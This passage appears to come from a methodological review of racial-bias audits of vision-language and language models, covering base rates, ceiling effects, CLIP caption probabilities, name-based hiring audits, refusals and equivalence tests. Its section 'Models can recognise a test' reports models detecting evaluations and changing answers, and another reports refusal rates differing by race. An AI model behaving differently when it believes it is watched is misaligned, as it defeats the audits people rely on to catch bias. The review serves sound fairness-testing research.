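An average can also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. Aigner and Cain define discrimination as pay that does not match productivity, so by their definition an employer who correctly estimates a group's average skill does not discriminate against that group. But if a model has learned what Black and white people earn, its averages measure pay, which past discrimination may have lowered for equally productive workers. Using those averages to judge what someone deserves would treat the result of discrimination as evidence of lower skill.

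A model's use of base rates matters most when its answer affects what happens next. Correctly guessing that a Black lawyer earns less than a white one doesn't change either salary. But if the model uses the same averages to recommend a lower salary for the Black lawyer, and the firm follows the recommendation, the pay gap continues and next year's averages will again seem to justify recommending less.

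### Judging the same text beside different faces

Population base rates matter least when the model can see everything it has to judge. The clarity of a paragraph depends on its words, so a model that has read the paragraph gains nothing from knowing the average for the writer's race. In the formula, r is close to 1 here.

An experiment published in 2025 used this approach with lecture excerpts. The experimenter generated pictures of four teachers (a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man) in the same classroom, and placed each of 4,000 excerpts over each picture. GPT-4o rated the excerpts from 1 to 10 for clarity, student engagement, coherence and pedagogical effectiveness.

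The excerpts came from English and mathematics classes at third-grade and graduate level. Of the 32 comparisons, half by race and half by gender, 18 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nine of these were differences by race, and the average ratings favoured the white teachers in seven and the Black teachers in two. All nine differences were small. The largest was 0.08 points, for the clarity of graduate mathematics excerpts, which averaged 6.05 with white teachers and 5.97 with Black teachers.

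Base rates could help explain a racial difference in ratings of student engagement or pedagogical effectiveness, because a class might respond differently to different teachers. They could explain almost none of a difference in ratings of clarity or coherence. All five significant racial differences on those last two criteria favoured the white teachers.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only two Black and two white faces, and thousands of excerpts can't make up for that. A slight difference in attractiveness between the faces, which Gulati and colleagues found to affect models' answers, might produce a gap of 0.08 points.

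In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, Kamruzzaman and Kim also kept the text the same. They showed four open models 300 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, 100 each of Asian, Black and white people, and asked how the person in the picture would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a short text. Base rates matter for this question because people from different backgrounds may really rate the same text differently, so a gap between groups in the models' answers is not necessarily a mistake.

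The wording also makes the results easy to misread. The prompt makes the person a reader of the text, but the paper's abstract describes the text as "attributed to a Black persona", which sounds as if the person had written it. A model that answers "not polite at all" more often for Black people is predicting that they would judge the text more harshly, not rating a Black speaker as rude.

Kamruzzaman and Kim could check the models' predictions because 1,484 people of known race and gender had already rated the texts. If the models had accurate expectations about each group, a portrait matching the rater's race and gender should have brought their predictions closer to the real ratings. In most cases, neither portraits nor written descriptions improved the predictions, and some made them worse. An accurate but very small adjustment might not improve the predictions noticeably, so the worsened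 predictions are stronger evidence of false expectations than those that merely failed to improve.

Racial gaps were smaller with portraits than with words such as "a Black man". Some models may have failed to recognize race in the portraits. When asked to identify the race of the person in each portrait, Llama 3.2 got 76 percent of the Black faces right and LLaVA got 79 percent. But Gemma 3 got 99 percent right, and its gaps were still much larger with words, so misread faces can't be the whole explanation.

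Base rates can matter more in hiring decisions than in ratings of a paragraph, because a résumé omits some of what an employer wants to know. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same résumé with and without a generated social media picture. The pictures showed applicants of three races and two genders in 25 settings, and the models answered ten questions about each applicant's competence. The study mainly tested whether the setting affected the scores, and it often did. A portrait on a rooftop raised the total score from the largest LLaVA model by 5.7 points.

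The comparison of races and genders covered only three small models, which disagreed. One gave white men at least 0.4 points more than any other group, while another gave Black applicants higher scores than applicants of other races. Real differences between groups of applicants can't explain why the models favoured different groups. But for the model that favoured white men, most settings changed the score by more than a point, so a mismatch in the backgrounds could easily outweigh a difference of 0.4 points.

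*PopResume* (2026) also compares résumés with and without generated profile photographs. It estimates a direct effect, meaning the part of a demographic difference in scores that does not work through the résumé's contents. Adding photographs noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 cases. The photographs may have made race and gender easier for the models to detect, so a screening system that looks fair on text alone should be tested again before anyone adds photographs.

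### When a model nearly always gives the same answer

A model can be equally sensitive to race on two questions but show a large racial gap on one and hardly any on the other, just because its base rate of yes responses is higher for one of them.

Suppose a vision-language model answers yes whenever an underlying score passes a threshold, as employers do in Neumark's model. The scores for white faces follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those for Black faces follow the same curve shifted down by 0.3. The table shows the results for easier and harder questions.

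| Yes, white faces | Yes, Black faces | Gap | "No" rate for Black faces divided by that for white faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 points | 1.2 |
| 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 points | 1.5 |
| 97.7% | 95.5% | 2.2 points | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 points | 2.6 |

The same shift of 0.3 produces a gap of 11.8 points when the yes rate for white faces is 50 percent, but only 2.2 points when that rate is 97.7 percent. This is a ceiling effect, in which a yes rate near 100 percent leaves little room for a gap. A floor effect shrinks the gap in the same way when the yes rate is near zero.

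The last column shows that Black faces become relatively more likely to get a "no" as the gap in points shrinks. Researchers could therefore rank the four questions in either order, depending on whether they reported differences or ratios. Converting the percentages to z-scores, as Neumark's correction does, gives a difference of 0.3 in every row.

This conversion needs at least some answers of each kind. If the model answers yes for every face, researchers can't tell whether race would affect its answers to a harder question. Ceiling effects also make a gap harder to detect. Researchers would need one answer for each of about 275 different faces per race to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in the first row at the usual significance level. For the gap of 2.2 points, they would need about 1,070 faces per race.

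The gap in percentage points is still the right measure of the effect on people if the model's yes rate stays the same in use. A system that approves 97.7 percent of white applicants and 95.5 percent of Black applicants treats most applicants the same way. But if an employer later used the same scores to fill a few places, the threshold would rise and this small gap could become much larger.

Refusals and constant answers can lead to a misleading finding of no bias. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal to answer as unbiased, and treats a model that answers yes to every question, or no to every question, as showing no discernible bias. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 refused the multiple-choice questions about people's income, education, politics and religion. Refusing may be the right response, but it doesn't show how the models would treat the same people in a task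 they accept.

Chat models can also leave parts of a rating scale unused. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's study, Llama 3.2 mostly answered "somewhat polite" whichever race the prompt named, and Qwen2.5 never answered "moderately offensive". A racial difference that would have moved an answer by one step might therefore not appear.

Side-by-side comparisons have a similar problem if the model can call a tie. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five language models on written cases about hiring, lending and medical triage. When two cases were identical except for one detail, the models declared a tie every time, whether that detail was race or a hobby. A forced choice has the opposite problem of magnifying small preferences.

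Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size to check that their test could detect them. Researchers who run face probes could do the same by adding a known penalty to the answers for one group and seeing whether their analysis finds it. This would show whether they had enough data, but it would not reveal a preference that was missing from the answers because of how the question was asked. They would need a different question to find that. *FairLens* includes 31 open-ended questions partly because they can bring out judgements based on appearance even in models that reliably choose "cannot tell" when that is an option.

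### Why CLIP's probabilities depend on the labels

When researchers turn CLIP's scores into probabilities, as Birhane and colleagues did, each caption's probability depends on all the other captions. The invented example below gives the cosine similarities of two faces with three captions. The last two rows use Birhane and colleagues' formula.

| | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "criminal" | 0.22 | 0.22 |
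| Score for "human being" | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score for "suspicious person" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "criminal" with only the first two captions | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Probability of "criminal" with all three captions | 3.5% | 4.5% |

With two captions, the Black face is 38 points more likely to get the label "criminal". Adding "suspicious person" as a third caption cuts the gap to 1 point, although the model, the faces and their scores are unchanged. The gap shrinks because the new caption fits both faces best and takes most of the probability from the other two. Birhane and colleagues used both "criminal" and "suspicious person" as labels, so a similar effect may have influenced their results.

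Researchers can avoid this by comparing the scores themselves. In the example, "criminal" has a score of 0.22 for both faces. The 38-point gap comes from "human being", which has a lower score for the Black face. A table that reported only the probability of "criminal" would not show the source of the gap.

Raw scores can also mislead, so Hausladen and colleagues subtracted the score for a neutral caption. If "human being" is the neutral caption in this example, subtracting its score from the score for "criminal" gives −0.02 for the white face and 0 for the Black face. "Criminal" therefore fits the Black face better relative to the neutral caption. Adding or removing other labels changes the probability of a single caption but not this difference.

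The correct result depends on why "human being" fits the Black face less well. If the model matches every description of a person less well to that face, a score of 0.22 for "criminal" is higher than expected, and the subtraction correctly reveals an association. If only "human being" fits that face less well, the subtraction makes a difference in that caption look like a difference in "criminal". Researchers can check by trying several other neutral captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a portrait of someone". If these fit both faces equally well, the probe has shown that the model matches the Black face less well to the words "human being", but not that it specially links that face to crime.

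## How does testing a model differ from testing employers?

Unlike an employer, a chat model can judge the same résumé under two names in separate conversations, with nothing carried over from one to the other. Researchers can therefore see how one decision-maker treats two applicants whose résumés differ only in the name, which they can rarely do when auditing employers.

### What becomes easier

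A model answers as often as researchers ask, and some models also reveal how close each answer was. A model chooses its next word by scoring every candidate word and converting the scores into probabilities:

P(yes) = exp(s_yes / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

Here s_k is the score of word k, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring word. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,500 sampled answers, but someone who can read the scores needs only one query.

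Probabilities can also reveal differences hidden by ceiling effects. A model that answers yes for every face may still give "yes" a probability of 99.9 percent for white faces and 99 percent for Black ones. That difference could matter if an employer later raised the standard. Researchers can usually read these probabilities in models they run themselves, but companies that sell access to a model may not reveal them.

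Neumark's correction, which needs applications of different quality, is also easy to apply when testing a model. Researchers can write applications at ten levels of quality, check that the levels change the model's answers, and pair each application with a Black face and a white face.

The result has to be interpreted differently for a vision-language model, however. In Neumark's statistical model, callbacks vary because employers differ in how they value or guess at unseen traits. A single vision-language model at temperature zero has no such variation, and at higher temperatures its answers vary randomly because of a setting that is the same for both faces. As with employers, the correction can't show whether Black applicants get less credit for their qualifications or are assumed to vary more.

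### One model is not a sample of employers

Kline and colleagues found that the 108 companies they tested differed widely in how much they discriminated. Asking one model 100,000 questions is like testing one of those companies very thoroughly, so it gives a precise estimate for that model only.

An audit result for a model may not hold for the same model under other settings. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave written medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning on and some with it off. The comparison patient, a white man, got the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. Differences between configurations were far larger than differences between patients. Companies also update models without changing their names, so someone who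 repeats a test a few months later may be testing a different version.

A biased model can do more harm than a biased employer. Heckman argued that prejudiced firms do little harm if Black workers can find enough jobs elsewhere. His argument is weaker if the other firms screen applicants with the same model.

### Two large audits, with names instead of faces

The strongest recent audits of models use written applications and signal race only through names. They are examples of careful model testing, but not evidence about how vision-language models respond to faces.

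In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published in June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan took about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, with the two candidates in a pair differing only in name. Each of the 14 models played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to one candidate at a time. The table shows five of the models, and its last column gives the gap in z-scores because the models answered yes at very different rates.

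| Model | Release | Yes rate | Only white name got yes | Only Black name got yes | Gap (white minus Black) | Gap in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 points | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 0.00 |
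| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points | −0.04 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correction for testing 14 models. Llama's gap is larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's in percentage points but smaller in z-scores, which allow for the ceiling effect in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The claim that the bias reversed between generations depends on a single model from 2023.

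In an audit published in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 existing applications for each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and put each of 40 names on every application. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in sets of four. Including some additional experiments, the audit used 40,726 requests.

The 36 planned comparisons covered four groups, three areas and three kinds of answer. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names (95 percent interval: 0.002 to 0.092).

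### Why the two audits differ

The number of different applications probably matters most. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test, the five models together made 600 decisions about Black names and 600 about white ones. The estimated gap was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600, and changing the name hardly ever changed the answer.

In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, the two candidates in a pair got different answers in 2 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. A name can change the decision only when an application is close to the threshold. A set of thousands of candidates and jobs will include many such applications, but a set of 12 applications may include almost none. Testing more names on the same 12 wouldn't add any, just as running more queries doesn't make up for having too few faces.

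The audits also had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao, Jiang and Yan found favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If it had the same gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit and the other four models there had none, the average gap would be about 0.2 points. Their hiring test could reliably detect only average gaps of about 0.5 points or more.

The two results are therefore compatible. The small rating advantage in the September audit is in the same direction as most of the gaps in the June audit. Both audits suggest that recent models favour Black names slightly, if at all, when they assess one written application at a time.

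### Models can recognise a test

Employers in a correspondence study don't know they are being studied. A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and this could change its answers. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also told different stories, the typical model did so only 2 percent of the time, and the gap rose to $121.

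Lukk suggests that the models may have detected an audit, or that the identical requests resembled bias tests in their training data. A more charitable explanation is that people with identical needs should get identical amounts.

The ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit support the charitable explanation, because they were just as universal when only a hobby differed. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because the models seldom split equally when the requests gave different causes of hardship. But a cause of hardship can be a reason to treat people differently, which a hobby usually isn't.

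The models did identify the tests when asked, though. Vohra and Ravikiran started a new conversation with each model, showed it a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. When the applications differed only in the racial signal, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list 100 percent of the time, and described a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words.

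The list exaggerates recognition because it suggests the answer. The models also chose the fairness option for 74 percent of sets that contained no racial comparison. When applications of varying quality disguised a racial comparison, the models chose that option for 70 percent of sets but brought up fairness without being offered the option for only 2 percent. The audit also cannot show that recognition caused the ties, because the models tied every identical set and recognised nearly all of them.

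*Value Leakage* (2026) gives better evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's answers, though its experiment was about donations, not race. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

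The rise from $36 to $121 may also be partly noise, because stories that differ leave plenty of room for chance differences that equal splits rule out. Both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. If no model had any bias, but each model's estimated gap had a standard error of $100, the average size would still be about $80.

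### What this means for two faces side by side

Two versions of one photograph that differ only in the person's apparent race look even more like a test than two identical résumés do. A model shown both will probably call a tie if that is allowed, and if it has to choose one, its answer can depend on the order of the pictures.

Showing each face in its own conversation avoids most of this, and researchers can still compare the two answers as a pair. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed applications one at a time, no model identified the request as a fairness test on its own. With the list of options, however, the share of answers that did so ranged from 10 to 96 percent depending on the model, so showing single applications makes the test less obvious but may not hide it.

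Sometimes the real task is a comparison, such as choosing whom to interview. Researchers can then disguise the test by giving each face a different application and rotating the faces:

| | Application A | Application B | Application C | Application D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Set 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| Set 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
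| Set 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

No single set reveals the test's purpose. Across the four sets, each race appears once with every application, so differences in the applications' quality cancel out. Each race should also appear equally often in every position on the list.

Models respond to the order in which applications are listed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

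The order of images also affects a model's answers. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one model's test accuracy varied between 30 and 38 percent when the images were shuffled. In an eight-image search task in *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), a model picked the seventh image 49 percent of the time and never picked the fourth.

Asking every question in both orders corrects for the effect of order only if researchers keep all the answers. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of faces in both orders. In 80 pairs it picks whichever face comes first, in 15 it picks the white face both times, and in 5 it picks the Black face both times. Researchers who discard the 80 inconsistent pairs will report that the model picks the white face 75 percent of the time. Counting each inconsistent pair as half a choice for each face gives 55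 percent.

### Refusals are missing answers

An employer who ignores an application has still made a decision about it, but a model that refuses to answer leaves a gap in the data. Models often refuse when the test involves faces. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing image tests. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues lost only 19.2 percent of their comparisons, perhaps because they asked how society would judge the people.

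Refusals can also depend on race. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models about generated pictures of people from five groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of questions about Asian people and 35.4 percent of those about Black people. The gap persisted with real photographs, but each test used only ten pictures per group. Four of the six models hardly ever refused.

Dropping the refusals undoes the benefit of random assignment. The faces are comparable when researchers show them to the model, but the ones it answers questions about may not be. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore recommend in *JudgeSense* reporting worst-case bounds, which show how far the missing answers could change the result.

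In this invented example, researchers ask a model whether it would interview people of each race:

| | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 900 | 810 |
| Answered yes | 540 | 405 |
| Yes, as a share of answers | 60% | 50% |

Among the answers the model gave, the yes rate is 10 percentage points higher for white faces than for Black faces. If all the missing answers would have been no for white faces and yes for Black faces, the yes rates would be 54 percent for white faces and 59.5 percent for Black faces. In the opposite case, they would be 64 and 40.5 percent. The true gap lies somewhere between −5.5 and 23.5 points, so the answers alone are not enough to tell which group the model favours.

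Lee (2008) developed narrower bounds for a similar problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*. He wanted to know whether a job-training programme raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme could affect who had a job. Using his method here would also require assuming that changing a white face to a Black one can cause a refusal but never prevent one.

Under that assumption, the model would have answered for 810 faces whichever race they showed. The 900 white faces with answers include these 810 and 90 others, which we can't identify. If all 90 got a yes, removing them leaves 450 yes answers out of 810, or 55.6 percent. If all 90 got a no, removing them leaves 540 out of 810, or 66.7 percent. The gap for the 810 faces is between 5.6 and 16.7 points, so the model favours white faces either way.

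Researchers can't observe the same worker both with and without training, but they can see whether a model answered for both versions of an edited face. They can compare the two answers when it did, and count the pairs in which it refused only one version. They should repeat each query, because *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) shows that some models refuse an identical request on one run and accept it on another.

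The difference in refusals is itself a difference in treatment, but tools that score the wording of answers for bias can miss it. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested this with text in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the researchers included the refusals, several scoring tools rated them as unbiased, which made the model look fairer to North Koreans. In a second set of prompts, a search for "I can't" missed 20 refusals because the model had used a curly apostrophe.

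To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a face as if it were the user's own photo, then asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused. The characters were more often health workers for Black users and lawyers for white ones. This is useful evidence about how a model treats its users, but it doesn't show how the model would judge an applicant in a photograph.

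### How to make "no difference" mean something

A study may find no racial gap because none exists or because the study wasn't sensitive enough to detect one. Placebo groups, planted disparities and equivalence tests help distinguish these cases.

Placebo groups show how large a gap chance alone can produce. Vohra and Ravikiran divided names of the same race and gender into made-up groups and ran them through the disguised ranking test, so any difference between the groups was a false positive. The same check would suit Hirota and colleagues' stories, because the occupations in two sets of 500 stories will differ somewhat by chance. Splitting the white users at random and comparing the halves would show how much.

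Planting a disparity of known size tests whether the analysis would miss a real one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's triage rankings, the analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were roughly the right size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Earlier research had reported gaps about that small.

Researchers can test the questions as well as the analysis by planting a bias in the model. Liao and colleagues trained three models to describe five brands, such as Boeing and Starbucks, negatively when shown pictures of them. Their method flagged 14 of the 15 altered models, and only 2 of 15 that had received similar training with neutral answers. Researchers could train a model to mark down Black faces in the same way and see whether a face probe detects it. If the probe misses the bias because the model always answers "cannot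 tell", the problem is the wording of the question.

An equivalence test asks whether the data can exclude any gap large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, m. They can then rule out a gap of that size if

|d| + 1.645 × SE < m

where d is the estimated gap and SE is its standard error. (The figure 1.645 gives a 5 percent error rate on each side.) Vohra and Ravikiran set m at 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking gap that Lukk had reported. Their first 150 disguised hiring sets could exclude only gaps above 0.174 positions, so finding no significant difference meant little. After they added 600 more sets, the result was

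0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052

which is below the margin. They did decide to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, and they say so. For lending and triage, their ranking tests remained too imprecise to exclude a gap of 0.067.

The same study can produce both informative and uninformative null results. None of the 1,386 comparisons in Young and Matthews' larger experiment was significant after correction. For pain ratings, they could exclude differences of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is good evidence of similar treatment on that measure. Their smaller experiment could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so its null result is hardly evidence of similar treatment.

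### Does the wording of the question matter?

The main evidence from faces comes from a test called GRAS. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) showed five small open models 5,010 photographs and asked about 100 traits, such as honesty and cruelty. They worded each question five ways, including "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?", for a total of 2.5 million queries per model. The probability of a yes, which they read from each model's scores, changed significantly with the wording.

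This shows that wording affects the overall rate of yes answers, but not that it affects the racial gap. If a new wording makes a yes answer 10 percentage points more likely for every face, the gap stays the same. To find out whether wording affects the gap, researchers have to compare the gap under different wordings.

GRAS also gives each model a bias score from 0 to 100, and all five scored 98 or more. The score is the percentage of traits for which a model's answers differ significantly between groups under any of the five wordings, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. If the five tests were independent, each at the 5 percent level, an unbiased model would still show a significant difference on about 23 percent of traits, so it would score about 23 instead of 0. Chance therefore can't explain scores of 98, but other differences between the photographs might, because the photographs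 were not matched and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for expression. The score also doesn't measure how large the differences are.

Some of the differences may come from a model's general tendency to answer yes to certain photographs, whatever the trait. BLIP-2 gave white faces an above-average chance of a yes on 52 percent of the positive traits and 98 percent of the negative ones, which looks more like such a tendency than favorable or unfavorable treatment of the people shown.

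Researchers also need to separate the effect of wording from the model's ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with 25 language models that judged texts. They gave each model the same instruction twice, then a reworded version, and subtracted the disagreement between the two identical runs. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when the models rated texts from 1 to 5, and by no more than 6 points when they chose between two answers. A salary band or a trustworthiness rating may therefore be more sensitive to wording than a yes-or-no question, although a yes-or-no question can also hide small changes.

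Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the hiring question changed the racial gap, again using names. At first, one rewording seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points compared with white names. Then they noticed that their schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the two rewordings changed the gap by only 0.01 and 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. A face probe can go wrong in the same way if the program that pairs faces with biographies gives one race weaker biographies.
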